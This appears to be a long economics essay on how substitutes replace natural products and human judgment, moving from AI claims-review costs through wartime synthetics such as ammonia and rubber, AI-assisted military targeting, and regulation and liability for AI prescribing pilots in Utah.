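| Full cost | $57 | $110 |

Review and errors account for $55 of the AI's $57 full cost, so they determine how much the insurer saves and whether it should switch. If the $2 fee fell to nothing, the full cost would drop only to $55, and if the fee rose tenfold, the AI would still be much cheaper than the adjuster. A 13-fold annual fall in the price of computing therefore makes almost no difference to this insurer.

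A model with a lower fee can cost more overall. If one charged 20 cents instead of $2 but was wrong 6% of the time, the insurer would save $1.80 on the fee and lose $5 on errors. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) makes the same point about rework. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that two equally accurate systems may also differ in how much checking they need. If a system presented its evidence clearly enough to halve the review time, this insurer would save $15 a claim, several times the system's fee.

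The insurer could also skip the review. If 12% of the AI's unchecked decisions are wrong, the best choice depends on how much a mistake costs.

| Cost of an error | AI alone | AI with review | Adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14 | $37 | $102 |
| $500 | $62 | $57 | $110 |
| $5,000 | $602 | $282 | $200 |

AI alone is cheapest when an error costs less than about $430, the adjuster is cheapest when an error costs more than about $2,270, and AI with human review is cheapest in between. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of paid work, describes the same division, with AI alone on low-value tasks, AI with human feedback in the middle and people alone where failure is most expensive. These thresholds change as the AI improves. If review brought the AI's error rate down to the adjuster's 2%, the adjuster would never be the cheapest option.

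The adjuster can respond as a grower would, by charging less. If an error costs $500, the insurer is indifferent between the adjuster and the AI when the adjuster charges $47, so the adjuster could keep the work by cutting the fee by just over half. But if reviewing the AI's decisions came to cost only $3, the adjuster would have to accept $20, or $5 if the AI also became as accurate as the adjuster. The review is also human work and protects some jobs for now, but it pays people $30 a claim where they used to earn $100.

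### Comparative advantage

Even if AI becomes cheaper than people at every task, including the cost of review and errors, many economists would still expect people to have work. They rely on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why two countries can gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. The economics writer Noah Smith applied the idea to AI in 2024. The argument holds as long as computing is scarce, so that using a computer for one job means giving up another.

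Suppose an hour on a powerful computer can produce either $500 worth of drug research or five tax returns. A person can prepare one return in an hour and would be almost useless at the research. The computer is better at both, but every return it prepares costs its owner $100 in lost research. The owner therefore gains by hiring people to do the returns at any wage below $100 an hour, no matter how little the computer costs to run.

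In the main reply, from 2025, Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that such a wage may be too low to live on. Suppose companies build so much computing capacity that the best remaining use of another hour of computing is worth only $20. A tax return now costs $4 in lost output, so nobody will pay a person more than $4 to prepare one. The person still has a comparative advantage in tax returns and can find work. But if food and rent come to $6 for each hour worked, the pay won't cover them. Restrepo's wage ceiling works the same way.

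The timing depends heavily on which estimate of AI price declines is right. If the machine's price for a tax return starts at $100 and falls 13-fold a year, it drops below $6 in about 13 months. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year it takes five and a half years, and at 17% a year about 15. Taxpayers who want a person to check the return would slow this down, and so would new uses for computing that keep it expensive. Machines may also lower the $6 by making food and clothing cheaper. Rent will be harder to lower, because machines can't make more land where people want to live.

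## What war does to substitution

In peacetime, buyers compare a natural product and its substitute on cost and quality. In wartime, an enemy navy may cut off the natural product, leaving buyers with nothing to compare. Synthetic ammonia and synthetic rubber both grew into large industries during world wars, so war can appear to make synthetics replace natural products.

A war can cut off the supply of a natural product, lead governments to pay for factories that investors wouldn't fund in peacetime, and spread knowledge of how to make the substitute. These effects last for different lengths of time. Trade in the natural product resumes soon after the war ends, but a factory may run for another 20 years, and engineers rarely forget how to build one.

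Suppose a pound of a synthetic costs 15 cents in materials and wages, plus 10 cents to pay for the factory. If the natural product sells for 18 cents, no investor will build the factory. If a government builds it during a war and then writes off the cost, the next owner can sell at 18 cents and make a profit. But nobody will replace the factory when it wears out, unless experience has by then cut the full cost from 25 cents to below 18.

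### Chilean nitrate and German ammonia

Farmers need nitrogen compounds for fertiliser, and armies need them for explosives. In the 1890s, nitrate deposits in Chile's Atacama Desert supplied almost four fifths of the nitrogen used in the world, and Chile still produced more than half in 1913, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

By then BASF, the maker of synthetic indigo, had found another source. The Haber-Bosch process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, at high temperature and about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, describes how hydrogen seeped into the steel of the first large reactors and made them burst. Carl Bosch solved this in 1911 with a soft iron lining inside a steel wall. In September 1913 BASF opened a plant at Oppau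 that soon made 30 tonnes of ammonia a day. At that rate, a year's output would have supplied about 9,000 tonnes of nitrogen, or 4% of what Germany used in 1913.

Germany bought a third of Chile's nitrate in 1913 but none in 1915, after the Royal Navy sank a German squadron near the Falkland Islands in December 1914. German explosives makers needed nitric acid, which they had mostly made from Chilean nitrate. They could also make it by reacting ammonia with air over a catalyst, but Travis judges that under normal economic conditions this could not have replaced Chilean nitrate even in a small way. In January 1915 the government agreed to give BASF six million marks towards a huge expansion. BASF later built a second, larger plant at Leuna.

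Meanwhile, Chile prospered. Its exports to the Allies grew so much that total shipments reached almost 3 million tons in 1916, more than before the war. The war increased demand for the natural product while Germany built up its synthetic competitor.

The table compares Germany's nitrogen use just before the war with world production about 15 years later, using figures from Travis and the Southland Times (1929).

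| Source of nitrogen | Germany, 1913 | World, about 1928 |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 52% | 24% |
| By-product of gasworks and coke ovens | 41% | 24% |
| Synthetic ammonia and its products | 2% | 35% |
| Cyanamide | 3% | 12% |
| Nitrate of lime | 2% | 6% |

Chile had lost more than half of its share, but export figures from Album Desierto show that it shipped 2.9 million tonnes in 1929, more than in 1913. Then the Depression reduced demand when synthetic capacity was already large. *From Boom to Bust* (Rodriguez Morales, 2026) recounts that prices fell by more than 90% and over 200 nitrate works closed. By the mid-1930s Chile produced less than a tenth of the world's nitrogen. *Fertilizer for Victory* describes how the remaining business recovered from bankruptcy before the Second World War.

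Travis suggests that without the war, synthetic ammonia might have remained no more important than many other new processes of the time. But BASF had already built Oppau with peacetime sales in mind, and the history of cyanamide, another nitrogen fertiliser, suggests that cost mattered more in the long run. The German government paid for new cyanamide works too, and output grew more than twentyfold during the war. But cyanamide, which is made from calcium carbide, needed far more electricity than Haber-Bosch ammonia did, and in peacetime ammonia overtook it. Wartime money had helped both, so it can't explain why ammonia came to dominate.

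### Rubber from government factories

Germany also made synthetic rubber during the First World War, because the blockade stopped shipments of natural rubber from Southeast Asia. *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (De Guzman, 2008) reports that Germany produced over 24,000 tonnes of methyl rubber. The rubber was poor, and nobody wanted it after the war.

The American programme of the Second World War had a much more lasting effect. In 1941 the United States made about 8,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber, most of it unsuitable for tyres. American Affairs puts output that year at 230 tons, probably because its figure excludes special-purpose rubbers. In early 1942 Japan's conquests cut off 97% of the American supply of natural rubber. The government's stockpile peaked that April at 634,000 long tons, which would have lasted less than ten months at the 1941 rate of use.

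*The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field, 2023) explains that private firms had been unwilling to risk their own money on synthetic rubber, which might have no market after the war. The government instead spent about $750 million on factories, which by 1945 made more than 830,000 tonnes a year. It also got competitors to cooperate. Twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tyre makers agreed to share patents and research on general-purpose rubber.

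During the war it was unclear whether this industry could survive the return of natural rubber. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported that the main synthetic sold for 36 cents a pound, while most plantations could make money at 8 or 9 cents. Estimates of the synthetic's postwar price ranged from 10 to 30 cents.

The price of synthetic rubber settled at about 18.5 cents, close to what natural rubber cost in the late 1940s, but the synthetic share of American rubber use still fell from more than 85% at the end of the war to about half by the mid-1950s. It might have fallen further, but a 1948 law required manufacturers to keep using some synthetic rubber for national security, and in 1950 the Korean War pushed the price of natural rubber above 70 cents. Chemists had also improved synthetic rubber by making it at a lower temperature, which made tyre treads last longer.

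Synthetics had only about 10% of the market outside the United States in the mid-1950s, according to De Guzman. The difference from the American share is a rough measure of how far the wartime programme had brought substitution forward. Other countries then built their own plants in peacetime, so synthetic rubber would probably have spread without the war, but more slowly. Natural rubber later regained part of the market.

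The programme's factories could make butadiene, the main ingredient, from grain alcohol or petroleum. Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026) points out that alcohol made sense in wartime, because the plants were simpler and cheaper to build and the country had large grain surpluses. But petroleum was a much cheaper raw material, and the postwar industry used it.

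Field doubts that the country needed the synthetic rubber factories at all. They made about 1.34 million long tons during the war. The government could have stored that much extra natural rubber beforehand by tripling its number of warehouses, and the rubber would have kept for three to five years. Jesse Jones, the official in charge of buying, thought a large stockpile was unnecessary and was waiting for lower prices. A blockade helps a synthetic product only if it lasts longer than the stocks of the natural one, so if Jones had bought more, natural rubber might have kept most of the American market for years longer.

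### Petrol from coal, and camphor

Germany began making petrol from coal at Leuna in 1927, using high-pressure methods that BASF had developed for ammonia. Imported petrol was far cheaper, so in 1933 the government guaranteed the plant a price that covered its costs and a profit. By early 1944 Germany was making about 124,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day, including nearly all of its aviation petrol.

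Germany's production of fuel from coal was as impressive as the American rubber programme, but little of it lasted. After the war Middle Eastern oil was cheap, and West German plants switched to refining crude. The United States, which had begun its own research in 1944, closed its demonstration plants in 1953. The oil industry had estimated that petrol from coal would cost more than three times as much as ordinary petrol. Both countries still knew how to make it, and Germany had many of the factories, but it was too expensive to compete.

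South Africa, by contrast, opened a coal-to-fuel plant in 1955. It had plenty of coal and no oil. The government expanded production after the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut off its main supplier of crude. A state that expects an embargo may keep paying wartime prices for fuel in peacetime.

War hurt synthetic camphor. Makers of celluloid, the plastic used for film, needed camphor, and Japan controlled most of the supply through the forests of Taiwan. The Berlin company Schering developed a synthetic version in 1905 and eventually made it cheaply enough to compete. But Schering made it from the turpentine of particular pines, which Germany had to import, and the blockade of the First World War cut off the supply. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Schering returned to the market only after the war, with heavy investment. The same war briefly revived natural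 indigo in India. Whether a blockade helps the natural product or the synthetic depends on which one relies on imports by sea.

### Seized patents and American invention

Knowledge is harder to measure than tonnage, but the United States came close to running an experiment when it seized German patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917. From 1919, a government-backed foundation licensed the patents to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) studied 727 licensed chemical patents. They divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, of which 336 had received at least one licence, and counted American inventors' patents in each field from 1875 to 1939.

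American chemistry was improving anyway, thanks to better training and tariffs on imports. To allow for this, the researchers compared changes:

effect of licensing = change in licensed fields − change in other fields

If inventors went from 0.1 to 0.9 patents a year in the licensed fields and from 0.2 to 0.85 in the others, the effect would be 0.80 − 0.65, or 0.15 patents a year. The actual estimate was also about 0.15, and Moser and Voena concluded that licensing increased American invention by about 20%.

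The war also made dyes scarce, and scarcity alone might have encouraged invention. Indigo patents provide a way to check this. The price of indigo in America more than tripled between 1914 and 1917, but the shortage affected all indigo research, licensed or not. Invention still rose more in the licensed fields, by about 68% for each additional licence. That increase is from a very low base, since the average field had only about one indigo patent every 25 years.

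The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, because a patent doesn't contain everything a manufacturer needs to know. BASF had left critical details out of its ammonia patent, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Firms also learned much more from using a licence themselves than from other firms' licences. At the chemical company DuPont, the effect of its own licences was about four times that of other firms' licences.

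One weakness is that firms chose which patents to license and may have picked fields that were about to grow. Moser and Voena tested for this by using all the enemy patents that firms could have licensed, and the results suggested that their main estimate was, if anything, too low. Seizing the patents did not seem to discourage German invention either. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* that it rose 28% in the affected fields.

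These cases suggest that war brings substitution forward, and that peacetime cost and quality decide whether it lasts. Ammonia and American synthetic rubber lasted, while methyl rubber, alcohol-based butadiene and most coal petrol did not. But war can also affect whether a substitute lasts, because what engineers learn during it can lower the peacetime cost. The cost of American synthetic rubber might have taken decades longer to fall from 36 cents to 18.5 cents if a government had not paid for the early mistakes.

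### Judgment in targeting

In war, an enemy can cut off the supply of human judgment. A person flying a small attack drone needs a radio link, and jamming breaks it. In Ukraine, manufacturers responded with software that steers the drone through the end of its flight after the operator has chosen a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

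AI also helps choose targets. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in 2024 that image-recognition software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February that year, and that people had checked its suggestions. Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, described a much looser process, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

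If the officers' account is right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. The officers also said that commanders had decided in advance how many civilian deaths were acceptable for each junior militant. People still made this value judgment, but a few of them made it once for thousands of cases, like the bank directors who choose one cut-off for every loan.

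American policy leaves room for such arrangements. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander may satisfy it by deciding beforehand what kind of target a weapon may strike, where, and for how long. Senior officials must generally approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews for urgent military need, so these reviews are easiest to skip during a war.

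The Pentagon is also building a command around such weapons to unite the military's drone efforts. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). Nine days before the memo, governments meeting in Geneva had agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

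### What would outlast a conflict

People who expect autonomous weapons to outlast the wars that produced them can point to all three effects. Factories and a command with its own staff will still exist after a ceasefire. So will the knowledge, including the two million hours of drone footage that one Ukrainian system had collected by the end of 2024, which developers can use to train AI. Armies also buy weapons for the next war rather than for peacetime, and they expect the enemy to jam their radios again. In this respect they are more like South Africa, with its petrol made from coal, than West Germany.

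They also argue that people make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some of the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer correctly recorded that it was climbing. The US government has argued in Geneva that automation can make attacks more precise and so protect civilians.

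Those who want human control restored reply that war changes which mistakes matter most. Suppose a ship detects an approaching aircraft, and losing the ship would be as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft. If the aircraft is hostile, waiting for a person to decide raises the chance of losing the ship by 20 percentage points. If it is harmless, a machine acting alone is 2 percentage points more likely than a person to shoot it down.

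| | War: half of approaching aircraft are hostile | Peace: 1 in 1,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk from waiting for a person | 10% | 0.02% |
| Added risk from letting the machine decide | 1% | 2% |

The machine is equally accurate in both columns, yet the ship should rely on it in war and on a person in peace. So a good wartime record is weak evidence for leaving the machine in charge afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross went further in 2021 and recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in war or peace. It objects to leaving decisions about life and death to sensors and software, which better accuracy would not change.

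Poison gas is a precedent for armies giving up a weapon. Fritz Haber, whose process supplied Germany with ammonia, also led its gas programme. A 1925 treaty banned the use of gas in war, and the main armies in Europe did not use it on the battlefield in the Second World War, though they had large stocks. But gas had rarely won battles, and each side feared retaliation. Drones that can find their own way through jamming are much more useful, so armies would have more reason to resist a ban.

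Automation looks most likely to last in the parts of targeting that are mainly prediction, such as sorting images and steering a drone in the last seconds of flight. Software does these tasks faster than people, and armies will want it in any future war. Letting software decide to attack without asking anyone is less likely to last, because its advantage depends on jammed links and a high proportion of real threats. Whether the 20-second review will last is harder to predict. The review saves staff time in peace as well as in war, and an intelligence service that has got used to checking names quickly may not rehire the analysts who checked them slowly.

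A war could also set AI back. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, the island whose forests once supplied the world's camphor. If Taiwan were blockaded, AI companies would still know how to build their systems but would be short of chips, just as Schering had a working process but no turpentine. Armies could keep running the systems they already had, but broken or outdated chips would be hard to replace, and people might have to take back some of the work.

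## How laws, standards and liability hold back or force replacement

Governments limit what buyers can choose in peacetime too. A medicine needs a licence before it can be sold, drug makers have to follow official test methods, and many decisions need a qualified professional's signature. A substitute that works as well as the original can wait decades for approval, or take the whole market within a year if regulators stop sales of the original.

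### Growth hormone and insulin

Children whose bodies make too little growth hormone stay very short. Animal growth hormone doesn't work in people, so doctors treated them with hormone from the pituitary glands of human corpses. A US government programme supplied it to nearly 7,700 children between 1963 and 1985, according to NIDDK's *National Hormone & Pituitary Program (NHPP)*. Laboratories extracted the hormone from many glands at once, so one infected gland could contaminate doses for many children.

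Doctors thought growth hormone taken from human pituitary glands was very safe until early 1985, when officials learned that three young men treated with it had died of a rapidly worsening brain disease. CDC's *Fatal Degenerative Neurologic Disease in Patients Who Received Pituitary-Derived Human Growth Hormone* reported that autopsies on two of them had found Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is incurable. The government immediately stopped distributing the hormone. That October, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a synthetic version that Genentech made in bacteria. It replaced the natural hormone within months and didn't have to be cheaper to do so.

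The rapid switch was possible because Genentech had been testing its hormone for several years. If the deaths had come to light in 1975, the government would have had to choose between a dangerous treatment and none. The synthetic hormone also ended a shortage, and doctors went on to treat many more children than the supply of corpses had allowed.

Insulin shows that a natural medicine can disappear without a ban. From the 1920s, manufacturers extracted insulin from the pancreases of cattle and pigs. In 1982, the FDA approved human insulin made in bacteria but left animal insulin on the market. Some patients who switched said they no longer noticed the warning signs of low blood sugar, although trials generally found no important difference. Manufacturers stopped selling beef insulin in the United States in 1998 and pork insulin in about 2006.

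A craft dyer can grow indigo for a few hundred customers, but an insulin maker needs a licensed factory that passes inspections, however few patients it serves. Suppose keeping such a factory costs $20 million a year. That adds $50 to each patient's annual bill if there are 400,000 patients, but $5,000 if there are only 4,000. The maker will probably stop production while thousands of people still want the product. Human services with high fixed costs could disappear in the same way, since a medical school, for example, can't run an accredited course for three students a year.

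### Horseshoe crab blood

Manufacturers must test injectable drugs for endotoxins, fragments of bacteria that cause fever and can kill. The standard test uses an extract of horseshoe crab blood, which clots on contact with endotoxin. Companies catch the crabs, bleed them and return most to the sea, but some die.

Factor C is the protein that starts the clotting. Scientists learned to make it without crabs, and *Atlantic Horseshoe Crabs and Endotoxin Testing* dates the first commercial sales of the synthetic version to 2003. Few drug makers bought it, because they already had a test that worked, only one company sold the new one, and no rule required them to look for alternatives to using invertebrates. *Saving the horseshoe crab*, a 2018 review, judged the synthetic just as effective as the crab extract and more consistent from batch to batch. It estimated that switching would cut demand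 for the extract by 90% and save about 100,000 crabs a year in North America.

The rules favoured the crab test because it was in the US pharmacopoeia, the official book of drug standards. Synthetic factor C counted as an alternative method, so a company had to prove that it gave comparable results before using it, as USP's *Use of recombinant animal-free reagents in the bacterial endotoxins test* explains. Suppose that, for each drug, this proof costs $150,000 and the new test saves $10,000 a year. The company would need 15 years to recover the cost, or three if official recognition reduced it to $30,000.

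Europe's pharmacopoeia published a chapter on factor C in July 2020. USP, the organisation that publishes the American standards, had proposed including it in 2019 but then changed course, and its chapter became official only on 1 May 2025, 22 years after the test was first sold. By then USP could cite a drug that the FDA had approved with a factor C test in 2018. The law had never forbidden the substitute, but each user had to pay to justify it.

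Recognition hasn't ended the crab harvest. Miller (2026) notes that the crab test is still acceptable, and *The yield of Limulus amoebocyte lysate (LAL)* lists drawbacks of factor C, including its higher cost and the need for some laboratories to buy new instruments. The Horseshoe Crab Recovery Coalition (2026), which campaigns for the switch, cites at least ten FDA-approved medicines to support its case, but complains that Massachusetts is raising its bleeding quota by more than 80,000 crabs. By contrast, a New York law will phase out the harvest, including for medical use, by 2029, according to ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

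AI systems start out in regulated professions much as factor C did, with the burden of proof falling only on the new method. A hospital has to show that the AI system is as good as its doctors.

### Margarine and food dyes

American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine at 2 cents a pound in 1886. In 1902 Congress raised the tax to 10 cents for margarine coloured yellow and cut it to a quarter of a cent for white margarine. Many states banned yellow margarine. A few required makers to dye margarine pink, until the Supreme Court struck down such a law in 1898. The farmers said they wanted to prevent fraud, though butter makers often coloured their butter too.

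Spriggs's critical price shows how the two measures worked together. The tax raised margarine's cost, and the colour rule raised the discount buyers wanted. In this example, margarine costs 15 cents a pound to make, and buyers want 3 cents off for yellow margarine and 8 cents off for white.

| Cents per pound | Yellow, no tax | Yellow, taxed | White, taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making it | 15 | 15 | 15 |
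| Tax | 0 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Quality discount | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Critical price | 18 | 28 | 23.25 |

Without the laws, margarine is worth making once butter costs more than 18 cents, but the laws raise that threshold to about 23 cents, even for white margarine.

Margarine output fell by more than half in the two years after the 1902 law, but makers adapted by selling white margarine with a packet of dye for customers to knead in at home. During the Second World War butter was scarce, and many families who tried margarine kept buying it. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, and margarine outsold butter by the end of the decade. Some Wisconsin residents drove to Illinois to buy yellow margarine until 1967, when Wisconsin became the last state to lift its colour ban.

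The laws probably delayed the switch to margarine, since by the 1930s Norwegians and Danes were eating several times as much of it as Americans. The tax lasted 64 years, long enough to protect a farmer who was 20 when it began for the rest of his working life.

The US government has recently been trying to bring natural food dyes back. Manufacturers preferred petroleum-based dyes because they were cheap and stable and didn't affect flavour (Food Industry Executive, 2026). In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would work with industry to remove six of them from food by the end of 2026. One of the six, Blue No. 2, is a soluble form of synthetic indigo.

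The announcement was a request, and the six dyes are still legal. Van Laack (2026), in *FDA’s Latest Nudge to Phase Out Petroleum-Derived Color Additives*, points out that withdrawing approval would take lengthy rulemaking and evidence that the dyes are unsafe. The FDA offered a marketing advantage instead. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), companies could previously claim "no artificial colors" only if they added no colour at all, but they can now do so when they use natural colours.

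General Mills promised to remove synthetic dyes from its American cereals by summer 2026, and Conagra from all its American retail products by the end of 2027. The companies might abandon these pledges if beet juice fades on the shelf and sales drop. In a Consumer Reports survey, 66% of American adults wanted a mandatory phase-out, but MarketScale reported that the federal programme was already slowing by June 2026.

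The FDA banned one dye, Red No. 3, in January 2025. A 1960 law forbids colour additives that cause cancer in animals, and high doses of Red No. 3 had caused tumours in male rats. The FDA said these tumours came from a mechanism that doesn't occur in people, but the law still required the ban.

### Laws that require a human decision

Some American states now reserve certain decisions for people. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Nevada passed a similar law that year. These laws are as easy to get around as the colour bans were, since someone in Illinois can still confide in a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy.

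California's rule is narrower. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny, delay or cut back care on the ground that a patient doesn't need it. This keeps a person responsible for the decisions most likely to hurt a patient, but a health insurer can still let software approve requests. If an insurer receives a million requests a year and software approves 900,000, people have to consider only the other 100,000.

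The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems but doesn't reserve decisions for people. For uses the Act calls high-risk, companies have to design systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Employers and other users have to assign oversight to someone with suitable training and authority. High-risk uses include many in education, employment, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Cooley and Leaseurope.

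An older EU law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid decisions that are fully automated and affect them significantly. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A bank therefore can't always satisfy the law by having an employee repeat the computer's answer, though having one read each file for a minute might be enough.

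### Utah's prescribing pilots

For more than a century, American laws have allowed only licensed professionals to prescribe medicines. Utah can waive its own laws for companies with promising technology, and in January 2026 it let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer questions and pay $4. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as the company kept to its contract.

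For each group of medicines, physicians check the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. DevStyler reports that the physicians have to agree with the AI more than 98% of the time in the first stage and 99% in the second. Doctronic has reported 97% agreement, which is below both thresholds if it measures the same thing. Of 2,317 requests made by the end of September, the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

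Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked the state to halt the pilot. The board's head, Alan Smith, summarised the reply as "And no, you don’t have a say in it" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Smith, a family physician, told reporters that patients' circumstances have often changed when they return after six months, so an old prescription may no longer suit them.

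Critics also wanted the AI to have access to each patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended encouraging this but not requiring it, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a requirement might exclude them. It added that pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills without reaching the prescriber. This is a fair comparison for a patient who has run out of tablets, but the memorandum conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's medicines treat. It also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several drugs were later removed, including one for irregular heartbeats.

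A second pilot goes further by letting AI issue first prescriptions. Nolla Health's system treats mild and moderate acne in adults and can choose only from approved creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

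A simple rule of statistics shows how much these stages can establish. If reviewers find no harmful error in n typical cases, then with 95% confidence

harmful error rate < 3/n (approximately)

Finding no harmful errors in 100 patients rules out only error rates above about 3%, and finding none in 500 rules out only rates above about 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne cream, but a rate just under 0.6% would still mean nearly 60 harmful errors among 10,000 patients. For a blood thinner, the state would want thousands of reviewed cases before it relaxed the checks.

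Federal law could still stop both pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements and that Nolla's system may count as a medical device. So far the FDA has taken a hands-off approach to Doctronic. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in states including Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services.

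### Who is liable when no person decided

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor took less care than a reasonable doctor would have, and that this caused harm. If software made the mistake, the patient has to find a company or person who was careless in building, choosing or supervising it, because software isn't a legal person and can't be held negligent.

Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, Utah's AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine in August still described terms that capped damages and required arbitration. The state was stricter with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's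 *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from its AI's output.

After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

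Injured people can also sue under product liability law, which requires them to prove that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The EU has settled the question with a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

These rules make companies pay for AI's mistakes, which should slow replacement. But negligence law can also push the other way. In 1928 two American tugs lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and neither did most tugs at the time. A court held the tugs' owners liable anyway in 1932, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

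cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a clinic could pay $5 a patient for AI that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations and cuts the chance of a serious mistake from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. If a mistake does $50,000 of harm, the AI prevents $40 of expected harm per patient, so a court might find a clinic negligent for relying on its doctors alone. If having a doctor recheck the AI's work costs $30 a patient and prevents another $5 of harm, the clinic can drop the recheck without being negligent by this test. Courts don't apply the test mechanically, and in medicine they usually defer to what other doctors do. As more doctors use AI, that custom will start to favour it too.

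Insurers might reach the same view sooner, because they see the claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless-taxi company Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles of driverless travel with those of human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. If results like this hold up, insurance for human drivers will look expensive by comparison. Saag reports in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* that Doctronic has malpractice cover that holds its prescribing AI to the same standard as a physician.

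An insurer also has to worry about many mistakes happening at once. Suppose doctors make 100,000 decisions a year and cause harm in 0.1% of them, at $50,000 a case. The insurer pays about $5 million a year, and rarely more than $6.5 million, because the doctors' mistakes are mostly independent. Now suppose an AI system making the same decisions causes no harm in 19 years out of 20, but in the other year a faulty update harms 1,000 patients. The insurer pays an average of $2.5 million a year, but $50 million in the bad year. A small insurer could prefer the doctors, even though they do twice as much harm on average. Some insurers are already cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

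### Does legal protection only delay replacement?

People who expect AI to replace most human judgment can point to margarine. Congress protected butter for 64 years, but butter still lost most of the market. Utah's waivers also show that protection can give way when it causes a shortage. Utah's AI office defended the renewal pilot partly by citing adults who have no regular doctor. Families similarly tried margarine when they couldn't get butter.

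The other cases fit the claim less well. The law forced the replacement of natural growth hormone with synthetic, and the government is now pushing food manufacturers back to natural dyes long after synthetic ones replaced them. New standards can also come after a substitute has become normal, so a profession that has lost work to AI could regain some of it.

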